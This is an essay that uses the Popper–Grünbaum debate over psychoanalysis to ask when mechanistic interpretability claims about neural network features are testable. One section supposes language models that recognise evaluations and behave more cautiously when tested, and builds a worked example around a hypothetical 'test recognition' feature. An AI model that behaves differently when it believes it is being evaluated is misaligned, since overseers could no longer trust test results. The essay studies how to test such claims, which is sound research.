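# What makes a mechanistic explanation of a neural network testable: lessons from the dispute over psychoanalytic interpretation

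## Interpreting patients and interpreting neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding its working parts and describing how they affect one another. Psychoanalysis, the treatment and theory of the mind that Sigmund Freud founded in Vienna in the 1890s, tries to explain dreams, slips of the tongue and neurotic symptoms by uncovering thoughts the patient is unaware of. Both produce interpretations, although as theories they have almost nothing in common. An interpretation is an investigator's claim about what something, such as a dream, a symptom or a signal inside a network, means or does, and it is usually made after the thing it explains has happened.

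For much of the twentieth century, philosophers argued about whether psychoanalytic interpretations could be tested. Karl Popper thought that no observation could count against them. Adolf Grünbaum thought that some of them were testable, and that the problem was the evidence analysts collected from their own patients. The argument never really ended, but it produced some fairly precise ideas about how an interpretation can look right and be wrong. Most of those ideas apply even when the object of study isn't a person.

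### From raw numbers to features

A neural network is a long calculation whose details nobody wrote. Most of this research deals with language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that fix what each layer does are called weights. An automatic training process adjusts them over a huge body of text until the model predicts well. The numbers the layers produce on a particular input are called activations. Anyone with access to the model can print them all, but this doesn't help much in understanding the calculation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from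 the problem that activations carry rich information about the computation, but a human reader sees only lists of numbers.

Trying to interpret a network by asking what each of its individual units, or neurons, responds to works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more things than it has neurons. It can do so if each thing has its own direction in the space of activations (a particular pattern across many neurons) and only a few things are present at any one time. Researchers call a direction or unit a feature when they take it to stand for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

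To find such directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction that stays the same for every input. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while holding down the number of coefficients in use at once. Sizes vary enormously. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 32 features, of which about five are active on a given input, while one that researchers built for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 had 16 million. The rebuilding is lossy, too. When the researchers put the 16-million-feature reconstruction in place of GPT-4's real activations, the model predicted text only as well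 as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this training procedure rewards directions that a human can understand. The autoencoder would score just as well if all of them were unreadable, and people look for their meaning only afterwards. This is easy to miss because researchers use "feature" for both the internal direction and the thing in the world that it supposedly represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use philosophers' terms for the two, calling the first the vehicle and the second the content. Saying "this feature stands for X" links a vehicle to a content, and that link is what needs evidence.

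A circuit is a subset of a network's features, other components and connections that carries out one task. Researchers usually expect a proposed circuit to closely reproduce the whole model's performance on that task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts B after the sequence ABABA. Part of the explanation is a pair of attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One head locates an earlier A, and the other picks up the token that came after it.

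### How a feature gets its label

The basic way to label a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most, read them, and name what they have in common. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a small example from a model that sorts news articles by topic. Their software displays snippets of articles that activate one of the features. The activating words concern sports statistics, so that becomes the label. The user can also type in a new sentence and see whether it activates the feature.

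With thousands or millions of features, nobody can read all the snippets, so another language model reads them. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* gives GPT-5 the 15 responses that activate a feature most and asks what they share. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten texts that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and ten that don't, for contrast. It also tells the model to look at the words before the marked ones, because these often help explain the activation. This is probably good advice, but it settles where the model should look before anyone has seen the examples.

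A more careful method uses one model to write a label and another to test it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first model receives up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, so that the label also reflects weak responses. The second model receives only the label and a set of passages from other articles, up to 50 that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and has to predict which ones activate it. A harder version of the test takes the inactive passages from places where a similar feature fires. A label that fits only the examples it was based on should do poorly on this test.

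So feature labels can be tested by checking whether they predict when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld repeat a caution from the OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure in 2023: a good score doesn't show whether a label captures what the feature does or only something that tends to accompany it. Suppose the sports feature really responded to any number close to a proper name. In a collection of news articles, "sports statistics" might still predict it well, and the mistake would show up only when someone changed the texts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar problem in a 2021 experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, where human readers gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They also worry that readers project familiar human concepts onto networks that may use unfamiliar ones.

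The newest method skips reading examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions are fluent but often contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes and putting more trust in claims that recur.

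### How an analyst reaches an interpretation

Freud also read for recurring themes, though he had a theory of why they were hidden. The theory centres on repression, in which the mind shuts an unacceptable wish out of consciousness and keeps it out. The wish persists and sends into consciousness what Freud, quoted in *Toward Psycho-robots* (2007), called "a disguised and unrecognized substitute for what has been repressed". Freud regarded a neurotic symptom as such a substitute, and as a compromise, because it expresses both the repressed wish and whatever repressed it. Dreams also express both. In *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis* (1922), Freud calls the dream as the dreamer tells it the "manifest content" and its hidden meaning the "latent thoughts".

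The analyst uses free association to get from the dream to the repressed material behind it. The analyst breaks the dream into elements and asks the patient what comes to mind about each one. The patient must report everything, even if it seems unimportant, absurd, irrelevant or too unpleasant to mention. Patients promise to follow this rule and then break it, and Freud took their objections as a sign of resistance, the force that keeps the material repressed. He also held that the associations patients want to hold back are, without exception, the most important ones.

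One of Freud's examples shows the whole procedure. A young woman, married for some years, dreamt that she was at the theatre with her husband and that half the stalls were empty. Her husband told her that a friend, Elise, and her fiancé had wanted to come too but could get only bad seats, three for a florin and a half. She thought they hadn't missed much.

Freud asked her about each part of the dream in turn. Her husband really had just told her of Elise's engagement. The empty stalls came from the previous week, when she had paid extra to book a play early, then found the theatre half empty, and her husband had teased her about her haste. The florin and a half reminded her of her sister-in-law, who had received 150 florins as a present and hurried to a jeweller's to spend it all. The number three reminded her only that Elise was three months younger than she was. She couldn't say why two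 people should need three tickets, and she declined to add anything more.

Freud noticed the hurry in tickets bought too early and jewellery bought in a rush. He connected this with the news of the engagement and reconstructed the latent thought as something like "it was foolish of me to marry so soon; I too could have found a husband later". He added, less confidently, that she might have had a husband a hundred times better for the money, since 150 florins is a hundred times one and a half. The woman accepted the interpretation but was surprised, because she hadn't known that she thought so little of her husband.

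### Where the two are alike and where they are not

The interpretations of the dream and the sports feature depend on the same step. Someone lays out a set of items, sees that they have hurry or sports statistics in common, and makes a claim about what lies behind them. Hurry appears only in the associations, not in the dream itself, and other themes fit the associations about as well. One is money (the extra charge for the tickets, the cheap seats, the 150 florins), which Freud includes in his interpretation as a second, less certain thought.

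The material is rich and the interpreter chooses which parts to attend to, so it is easy to find a satisfying story, whether or not that story is true.

Neural networks are much easier to study than patients in nearly every way that the two differ. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the ways in which that work is easier than neuroscience. A psychoanalyst has far less to work with than a neuroscientist.

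- Researchers can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise, and if they forgot to record something they can go back to the very same neurons. An analyst can ask about a dream again, but by then the patient has already heard the question once, and perhaps the answer too.
- All the connections and weights are there to read. Nothing comparable exists for a patient.
- Researchers can copy a network, switch parts of it off, force others on, or rewrite them, and run the same input again to see what changes. They can also compare it with a twin whose weights are random.
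- Everyone can study the same network. The essay's author and collaborators all know one particular neuron in an image model as a car detector, and any doubter can go and look. Freud told his audience that an analysis admits no spectators and that they could learn about it, strictly speaking, only by hearsay.

Analysts do have one advantage over researchers who interpret networks. They share a language and an ordinary human life with their patients, so their guesses are at least roughly the right kind. Networks can solve problems in ways that are stranger to us. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. People do this by carrying, but the network used Fourier transforms (a way of breaking patterns into waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues also mention image models that identified fish partly by the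 fingers of the anglers holding them.

For many purposes, neuroscience is a better comparison than psychoanalysis. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) develops this comparison on the grounds that both fields look for the mechanisms behind a complex system's behaviour and that neuroscientists have had longer to think about the obstacles. The psychoanalytic dispute has a narrower use, which is to help find where inferences from material to meaning are weak. It doesn't show that interpretability research is as weak as critics say psychoanalysis is, since a researcher who doubts a label can usually run an experiment that no analyst could. But researchers may not do so often enough. Sharkey and colleagues, most of whom work on interpretability, say that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

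### What "mechanistic" adds

Much of the earlier work on explaining networks produced heat maps. For an image classifier, a heat map (or saliency map) marks the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. The map is post hoc because it explains an answer the classifier has already given. If the answer was "dog", the map might highlight the ears, but it doesn't show what the network did with them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps, which were attracting growing scepticism.

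Mechanistic explanations are also mostly post hoc, since someone notices a behaviour and then looks for its cause. They differ from psychoanalytic interpretations in what they predict. Williams and colleagues adopt an account from philosophy of science, on which a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. An explanation of that kind has implications for what will happen if someone changes a part. Šekrst and Geld describe a good example. When Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature that researchers had labelled "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

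By this standard, "this feature stands for sports statistics" is not yet a mechanistic explanation. It correlates an activation with some inputs but doesn't describe what the activation does next. Many people would still call it mechanistic, because the word's meaning has drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest requires a causal account that runs through the network's internal states, while a looser one covers any research into a model's internals. The other two are cultural. One covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, and the other covers all interpretability research. Some researchers want a still stricter rule that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Even the ABABA explanation fails that rule, since it doesn't cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

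Researchers also disagree about what a network's parts are. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", which suggests that there is one right way to divide it. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, its cells or its molecules, depending on what they want to know, and a network may well allow several decompositions too. If so, two researchers could name different parts for the same behaviour and both be right, as long as the parts each names actually cause it.

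## What it takes for an interpretation to be refutable

An interpretation is refutable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Psychoanalysis helped lead Popper to make refutability the mark of a scientific theory. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls that the students he knew in Vienna in 1919 were discussing Einstein, Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler, a former associate of Freud's who traced people's behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper did some social work with Adler and once told him about a child whose case didn't seem particularly Adlerian. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

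Popper's joke contains most of the argument. If Adler had also read the earlier thousand cases through his theory, they showed only that he could apply it to them. Popper suspected that Adler could have applied it to any case.

### Popper's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it.
2. No conceivable human behaviour would refute psychoanalysis.
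3. Therefore psychoanalysis is not scientific.

Popper argued that psychoanalysis was untestable, not that it was false. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

Popper supports the second premise with an example. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of an unacceptable drive into something admirable. An Adlerian can explain both by inferiority feelings, since the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that would have refuted either theory. Admirers of the theories took this as the best argument for them, but he came to think it was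 their weakness.

Einstein's theory of gravitation was his contrast. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition took such photographs in 1919 and found the shift. Had the shift definitely been absent, the theory would have been wrong. Popper was impressed by the risk, because before Einstein everybody would have expected a different result. (He admits in a footnote that this is a little too simple. Classical physics could account for about half of the shift, on the assumption that light behaves like a stream of projectiles, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.)

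### What a result is worth when every result fits

Popper had no use for the idea that evidence makes theories more probable, but probabilities are the easiest way to see what goes wrong in his example. How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result, if it is false)

To get the odds on the hypothesis after the result, multiply the odds before it by this ratio. The result supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence either way, however well it fits the hypothesis.

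Suppose someone gives a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that a certain man has a particular unconscious conflict. The man comes across a child by a river and will either drown the child or rescue it. If the hypothesis explains both outcomes equally well and gives no reason to expect one over the other, a rescue is as probable with the conflict as without it, say 50% either way. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the odds would stay at 1 to 4 after either a rescue or a drowning.

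Now suppose that the hypothesis makes a rescue 90% probable, while a rescue is still 50% probable without the conflict. A rescue then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 31%. But the hypothesis now makes a drowning only 10% probable, so a drowning would have a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and would lower it to about 5%. Because the probabilities of the two outcomes have to add up to 1, a result can support a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted against it.

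This also shows that a good theory can fit both outcomes, as any decent theory of the weather fits both rain and sunshine. A theory is at fault when it fits both equally well on every occasion, so the words "with equal ease" in Popper's description of the two men matter more than they seem to.

Grünbaum drew a closely related distinction between positive and supportive instances of a theory. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, illustrates it with Grünbaum's example of coffee as a cure for colds. Someone with a cold drinks a lot of coffee for two weeks, and the cold goes away. This is a positive instance because it is what we would expect if the hypothesis were true. But it isn't supportive until we know how people with colds fare without coffee, and colds tend to be gone in two weeks anyway.

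### Did Freud's theory rule anything out?

Grünbaum criticized psychoanalysis as a science, but he thought Popper had made the wrong objection. Some men harm children and others rescue them, so a good psychology should be able to explain both. The explanations are suspect only if the analyst is free to attribute repression to one man and sublimation to the other after hearing what they did, without independent evidence of either. Popper never showed that psychoanalysts allow themselves more of this freedom than physicists do. He also invented the example instead of taking one from Freud, and a single example couldn't establish the second premise, because it covers everything the theory implies.

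A claim about a necessary cause is hard to prove, but one clear counterexample refutes it. Freud's (1915) *A Case of Paranoia Running Counter to the Psycho-Analytic Theory* describes a young woman who appeared to be paranoid. Freud held at the time that paranoia always has a repressed homosexual attachment behind it, so one paranoid person without such an attachment would refute his theory. At first the woman gave no sign of one. Freud wrote that "either the theory must be given up", or she wasn't paranoid and he had to agree with her lawyer that what she complained of had really happened.

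At a second interview the woman told him more. Freud decided that she did have the attachment, to an older woman she worked under, and he kept the theory. Grünbaum's point still holds, because Freud had acknowledged in print which finding would refute the theory. The case is less convincing as an actual test. A repressed attachment is by definition one that the patient can't report, so whether there is "no sign" of it depends on how long the analyst keeps looking, and Freud had a reason to keep looking until he found it.

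Grünbaum's other examples are mostly cases in which Freud did accept evidence against his views. In 1897 he abandoned the hypothesis that hysteria in adults comes from actual seduction in childhood, partly because it implied that an absurd number of adults were abusing children. In 1909 he recognised that the life history of a patient known as the Rat Man contradicted his account of the causes of obsessional neurosis. In 1933 he acknowledged that the recurring dreams of soldiers with war neuroses refuted part of his theory of dreams. Grünbaum adds a prediction that can be tested outside psychoanalytic sessions. If repressed homosexuality is necessary for paranoia, male paranoia should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens.

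I find it hard to read that list and still believe the second premise as Popper stated it.

Ernest Nagel argued in 1959 that Freud's formulations were so loose that nobody could settle, before looking at the data, what they implied and what they only suggested. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and John Hospers replied that unconscious hostility towards one's father, for example, can be expressed in many ways, but the list is finite. No single act would refute the hypothesis that someone has this hostility, though a whole pattern of behaviour might. If they are right, such hypotheses are refutable, but only to a low degree. Popper allowed for this, since he held that testability comes in degrees.

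### Claims that nobody tries to refute

In 1970 the philosopher Frank Cioffi made a different charge, that Freud's procedures were designed to avoid findings that would contradict his theory. Cioffi thought that such findings must be possible, and that the people who hold a theory must also proceed in a way designed to discover whether they exist.

Von Eckardt lists the devices that Cioffi found in Freud. Freud's hypotheses start with a narrow, definite meaning and become broader and vaguer once awkward evidence arrives. At first he accepts evidence that outsiders could check, such as the behaviour of children, the actual sexual histories of neurotics and the results of treatment. When this evidence doesn't support him, he falls back on material from the analytic session, as interpreted by a trained analyst. He also has so many mechanisms to choose from that he can always link a symptom to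 the meaning he expected, and the various meanings of one symptom needn't even be compatible.

Grünbaum reexamined the passages Cioffi relied on and concluded that Cioffi had mishandled them and that evidence did matter to Freud's reasoning. But he conceded that most of Freud's defenders, and sometimes Freud himself, had been stubbornly unwilling to accept unfavourable evidence. So the quarrel was largely about how common and how deliberate this resistance was, which is a question about people's habits that the logic of the theory can't settle.

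Grünbaum also stated a rule that would prevent the change from a narrow claim to a vague one. Whether a theory implies a result must not depend on whether anyone knows if the result is true. An analyst breaks this rule by deciding only after the rescue that the theory implied sublimation all along. The rule applies equally to someone who reads a feature's activations and then decides what its label "really" meant.

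People use "unfalsifiable" for both Popper's charge and Cioffi's, and sometimes for theories that are simply wrong, so the three are easy to confuse.

- An irrefutable claim is compatible with every possible observation. More data won't help, and somebody has to reword it.
- An untested claim would be false if certain things happened, but nobody has looked. Grünbaum's prediction about the decline of paranoia was in this state when he made it. What it needs is a study.
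- A refuted claim has met an observation that contradicts it, like the seduction hypothesis of 1897. Its supporters should drop it or replace it with a different claim.

A claim that has been refuted must be refutable, so critics can't be right to call the same claim both unfalsifiable and false. They may well be talking about a definite version that failed and the vague version that replaced it.

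### The same demand on neural networks

Neural network researchers took up Popper's demand fairly early. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opens with a quotation from him. Leavitt and Morcos complain that the field relied on attractive pictures and intuition, and that researchers seldom said what result would count against their reading of a picture. They warn that looking through visualisations can work like a Rorschach test, in which people reveal themselves by what they see in inkblots.

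Their most useful contribution is a worked example in which they improve one hypothesis step by step. The hypothesis is about neurons that respond selectively to one kind of thing, such as curves.

| Grade | Hypothesis | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | "Foundation" is so vague that nobody can say what the alternative would be. |
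| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. | It could be false, but such neurons might exist even if they did nothing important. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It names an experiment and a result. |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those should do more damage. | It names a rival and says which result would favour it. |

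The weak hypothesis shows why being refutable isn't enough. It is refutable in Popper's sense, because someone could search and find no selective neurons. But if such neurons turn up about as often when selectivity is unimportant as when it is important, finding them has a likelihood ratio near 1. By asking for a rival and a baseline, Leavitt and Morcos were in effect asking researchers to consider how likely the finding would be if the hypothesis were false.

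Leavitt and Morcos also describe a claim that was put to a test of this sort. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative, in a network trained to predict text. Two years later, another team removed the neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The neuron did correlate with sentiment, but the result clearly refuted the stronger claim that the network depended on it. Leavitt and Morcos point out that even the strong hypothesis in the table has a limit of this kind. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how a network that developed with the neuron performs without it, but not whether networks need to develop such neurons at all. To find out, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and these networks performed about as well and sometimes better.

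Five years later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) proposed in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable. It must also be about the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, and trace the causes step by step. Under this definition, an irrefutable account of a feature doesn't count as a mechanistic explanation, even a poor one.

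Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain each of the other three properties but not falsifiability, even though much depends on how one reads the term. If it means only that some conceivable result would contradict the explanation, the weak hypothesis in the table passes. The definition also doesn't require that anyone has tried to refute the explanation. But they also want an explanation to match what the network computes at every layer, so one that gets the right outputs by the wrong steps would still be false. An explanation that makes more claims about these intermediate steps can therefore fail in more places.

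Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want to use interpretations to repair models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that this requires claims with a stable internal part, predictable effects from changing that part, and clear criteria for success and failure. Features often don't meet these requirements. Changing one may affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input but not on a similar one, or several different features may seem to control the same behaviour. The paper rates four families of methods for falsifiability. Only concept bottleneck models, which are built to reason through concepts that experts specify beforehand, get a clear yes. Sparse autoencoders and probes (small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations) get a "maybe", and attention maps get a no.

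One of their examples is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must assign the doctor a gender. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads to the masculine form might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might respond to men, in which case it isn't. Both readings predict the same activations on the training data, so even a million sentences from it would leave the ratio at 1. A sentence about a man with another job could distinguish them.

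Lee and colleagues conclude that causal interpretations "often fail to be falsifiable", but I think they conflate two of the situations described above. When an intervention that should change a behaviour doesn't, the claim behind it was falsifiable and turned out to be false. In another of their cases, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing harmful requests, and the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. That refutes the claim that it is a refusal feature everywhere. In the doctor example, however, the existing data fit two readings, and deciding between them requires other data. The distinction matters in practice because users of a method that keeps producing refuted claims can find out that it is unreliable.

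### One claim in four wordings

People who evaluate language models want to know whether a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, because a model that can might behave better when tested. A researcher might find a feature, read the texts that activate it most, and claim that it represents the model's recognition that it is being tested. This claim could mean at least four things, and whether anyone could refute it depends on which one the researcher means.

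Suppose someone proposes that a feature has something to do with the model's sense, at some level, that it is being tested. If the feature is active during a test, they can say the model has noticed. If it is inactive, they can say the model hasn't noticed this time, or that its recognition is showing up somewhere else. If it is active during an ordinary conversation about tax forms, they can say the model must have suspected a test. Each reply is reasonable on its own, which is probably why people make them, but together they cover every result, so no result could refute the interpretation. Repression and sublimation worked the same way in Popper's example, where they explained both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who sacrifices his life trying to save the child.

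**The feature is active on some of the prompts used in tests.** This claim could be false, but it would also be true of a feature that responded to multiple-choice questions, strange hypothetical situations or stiff prose, because tests tend to contain these.

**The feature is more active on test prompts than on ordinary prompts matched for topic, length and format, in at least 80% of pairs from a collection the researcher hasn't looked at.** A feature that responds to stiff prose or multiple-choice format should now fail. But this claim is still only about what information the activations carry, and the model might not use that information.

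**Changing the feature changes the model's behavior by stated amounts.** Suppose the model refuses a certain kind of borderline request 60% of the time in tests and 40% of the time in matching ordinary conversations. The researcher makes four predictions, any of which could fail. First, suppressing the feature during tests will close at least half of the 20-point gap. Second, copying its test-time value into ordinary conversations will raise refusals there by at least ten points. Third, doing the same with a feature for multiple-choice format will change refusals by less than three points. Fourth, the model's arithmetic will stay as good as it was.

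The last two wordings draw on Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who adapt three conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and altering the activations must be able to make the model misrepresent it. The third condition makes sense because a signal that could never be wrong about tests wouldn't be representing them.

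To compare the wordings, suppose we start out 20% confident that the feature represents recognition. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Wording | Chance of the predicted result if the feature represents recognition | Chance if it doesn't | Confidence if the prediction succeeds | Confidence if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to do with recognition | 100% | 100% | 20% | It can't fail |
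| Active on some test prompts | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Separates matched pairs | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Changes behaviour by stated amounts | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |

The most precise wording is also the most likely to fail, because the stated amounts could be wrong even if the researcher is broadly right. A researcher who expects colleagues to treat any failure as an embarrassment therefore has good reason to prefer the vaguer wordings.

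In the 1960s, another scholar restated some of Freud's vague formulations precisely and announced that they were testable. Michael Martin objected that the precise versions were the scholar's own. Almost anything becomes refutable if someone else is allowed to rewrite it, and if the rewritten claim fails, a defender of the original can say that Freud never meant that. The researcher therefore has to agree beforehand that the fourth wording is what the announcement meant. Even then, the experiment doesn't show that the model recognizes anything, because all four predictions could come true of a signal that marks a text as looking like a test and makes the model more cautious. Anyone who thinks recognition is more than this should say what further result it would lead us to expect. Without such a result, the word adds nothing to the explanation and can be dropped.

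### If interpretation is about meaning

Some philosophers, most famously Jürgen Habermas and Paul Ricoeur, would reject this approach. They read psychoanalysis hermeneutically, as an effort to understand meaning that is closer to reading a text than to finding causes in nature. On this view, interpretations aren't the sort of claim an observation could refute, so it is a mistake to ask which observation would refute one.

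As Von Eckardt presents him, Habermas holds that psychoanalysis gives patients a general kind of story with which they can reconstruct their own lives, and that an interpretation is valid only if the patient comes to recognise themselves in it. He accepts that repression causes symptoms, but holds that the patient can dissolve this causal connection through reflection, which no one can do to a law of nature.

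Grünbaum answers with the example of a metal bar that lengthens when heated and returns to its old length when cooled. Cooling removes the effect without dissolving the law of thermal expansion, and it works because that law holds. Freud's explanation of therapy has the same form. If a neurosis can't persist without repression, then lifting the repression should end it, and such a cure relies on the causal connection throughout. Whether cures show that the interpretations were true is a separate question, which Grünbaum also discussed at length. Freud didn't require the patient's recognition either, since he was prepared to uphold an interpretation that the patient rejected if the rest of the material supported it.

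I think this answer succeeds against anyone who wants to keep Freud's explanations of symptoms, because "This wish produced your symptom" makes a causal claim. It succeeds less clearly against someone who gives those explanations up. A person may value a reading of a dream because it makes sense of their marriage, without believing that anything in particular produced the dream. Such a reading can't be refuted, but the person can't use it to explain why the dream occurred.

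The same choice is open for neural networks. A researcher can offer "sports statistics" as a convenient way to read a list of examples and claim nothing more for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations epistemic, meaning that they help a person predict or picture what the network does but needn't correspond to anything real inside it. That is harmless until someone relies on the label to change the model's behaviour, for example by suppressing the feature to stop the model talking about sport. Researchers want labels mostly for such uses, so few of them could maintain the hermeneutic defence for long.

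### If the science is too young

The other objection comes from inside the field, and I find it more persuasive. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that scientists trained in mature fields demand sharp tests too early. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between two theories of gravity because almost all the plausible theories are already known. Researchers in a new science don't yet know what the plausible explanations are. A nineteenth-century physicist could have tested many explanations of why the sun shines and rejected them all, because none would have involved nuclear physics.

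They also distrust metrics adopted too early. A researcher defines a score, says that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measures it carefully, although the doubtful step was the definition. This happened in their own group, where a change to the way they trained feature-finding networks looked promising on the summary statistics. They discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves.

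Olah and Jermyn recommend looking for structure too elaborate to be noise or a product of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need a significance test, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first. They think the pattern of connections between curve-detecting neurons in one image network is convincing in the same way.

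This is a good argument for looking before testing. Researchers can collect examples, follow up whatever is striking and propose new labels without apologising for the lack of a null hypothesis. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise wants wild exploratory experiments to continue alongside careful theory, and would rather judge the field claim by claim than dismiss it as a whole. But the argument supports only the conclusion that something is there, not a particular interpretation of it. Hooke's drawings established that cork is full of little compartments, but not what the compartments were for. Olah and Jermyn also allow that people could still argue over the interpretation of the curve detectors.

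Psychoanalysis was defended this way too. In the 1960s the philosopher B. A. Farrell called it a protoscience, a speculative synthesis that went far beyond the evidence but had organised many observations and deserved to guide research. That defence was reasonable for a young field, but it becomes less reasonable with every decade in which the tests don't follow. Interpretability researchers have much less excuse for a long wait, because they can often test a label the day they think of it.

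Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with this sort of work. They give the example of saliency maps, some of which look richly structured mostly because the original photograph was. They say one has to consider every possible source of a pattern before trusting it, and they have in mind the input and the measuring method. When Freud interpreted a patient, he was himself another possible source of the pattern.

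## Evidence shaped by the investigator's own framing

Suppose the way Freud asked about the theatre tickets had made his patient think of her early marriage. Her associations would then have fitted his interpretation because he had put the idea into her head. This influence, by which an investigator's expectations produce the evidence that seems to confirm them, is called suggestion. Azcona, in *Hacia una redefinición del problema de la sugestión en psicoanálisis*, adds that it usually comes from someone with authority and works without the other person noticing it or thinking it over. Freud described it similarly in 1888, saying that a person accepts an idea as if it had arisen in their own brain, without asking where it came from.

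Selective attention is a different fault from suggestion. The patient might have talked, unprompted, about money as much as about haste, and Freud might have remembered mostly the haste. Her words would still be sound evidence, and anyone with a full record of the session could correct his lopsided reading of them. A full record helps much less against suggestion, because it also contains the ideas he planted. Freud could also have made an ordinary mistake unrelated to his hopes, like a doctor who misreads a rash that any other doctor would have misread.

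Selective attention, suggestion and plain error can be told apart, at least in principle, by changing what the investigator expects. If a reader with a different theory reaches a different conclusion from the same transcript, selective attention is probably the cause. If the patient says different things when an analyst with a different theory conducts the session from the start, that points to suggestion. If neither change makes any difference and the claim is still false, it was a plain error. The second comparison is always imperfect with people, because nobody can return a patient to the state they were in before the first analyst spoke to them.

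Suggestion can make a patient's agreement useless as evidence for an interpretation, even if the interpretation is true. If she would have agreed with Freud whether or not he was right, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### From Fliess to Meehl

Freud's closest friend, the Berlin physician Wilhelm Fliess, made this complaint early. When the two fell out at the Achensee, an Austrian lake, in 1900, Fliess taunted Freud that the thought-reader merely reads his own thoughts into other people. This could mean either that Freud was changing what his patients said, through suggestion, or that he was changing only what he heard, through selective attention.

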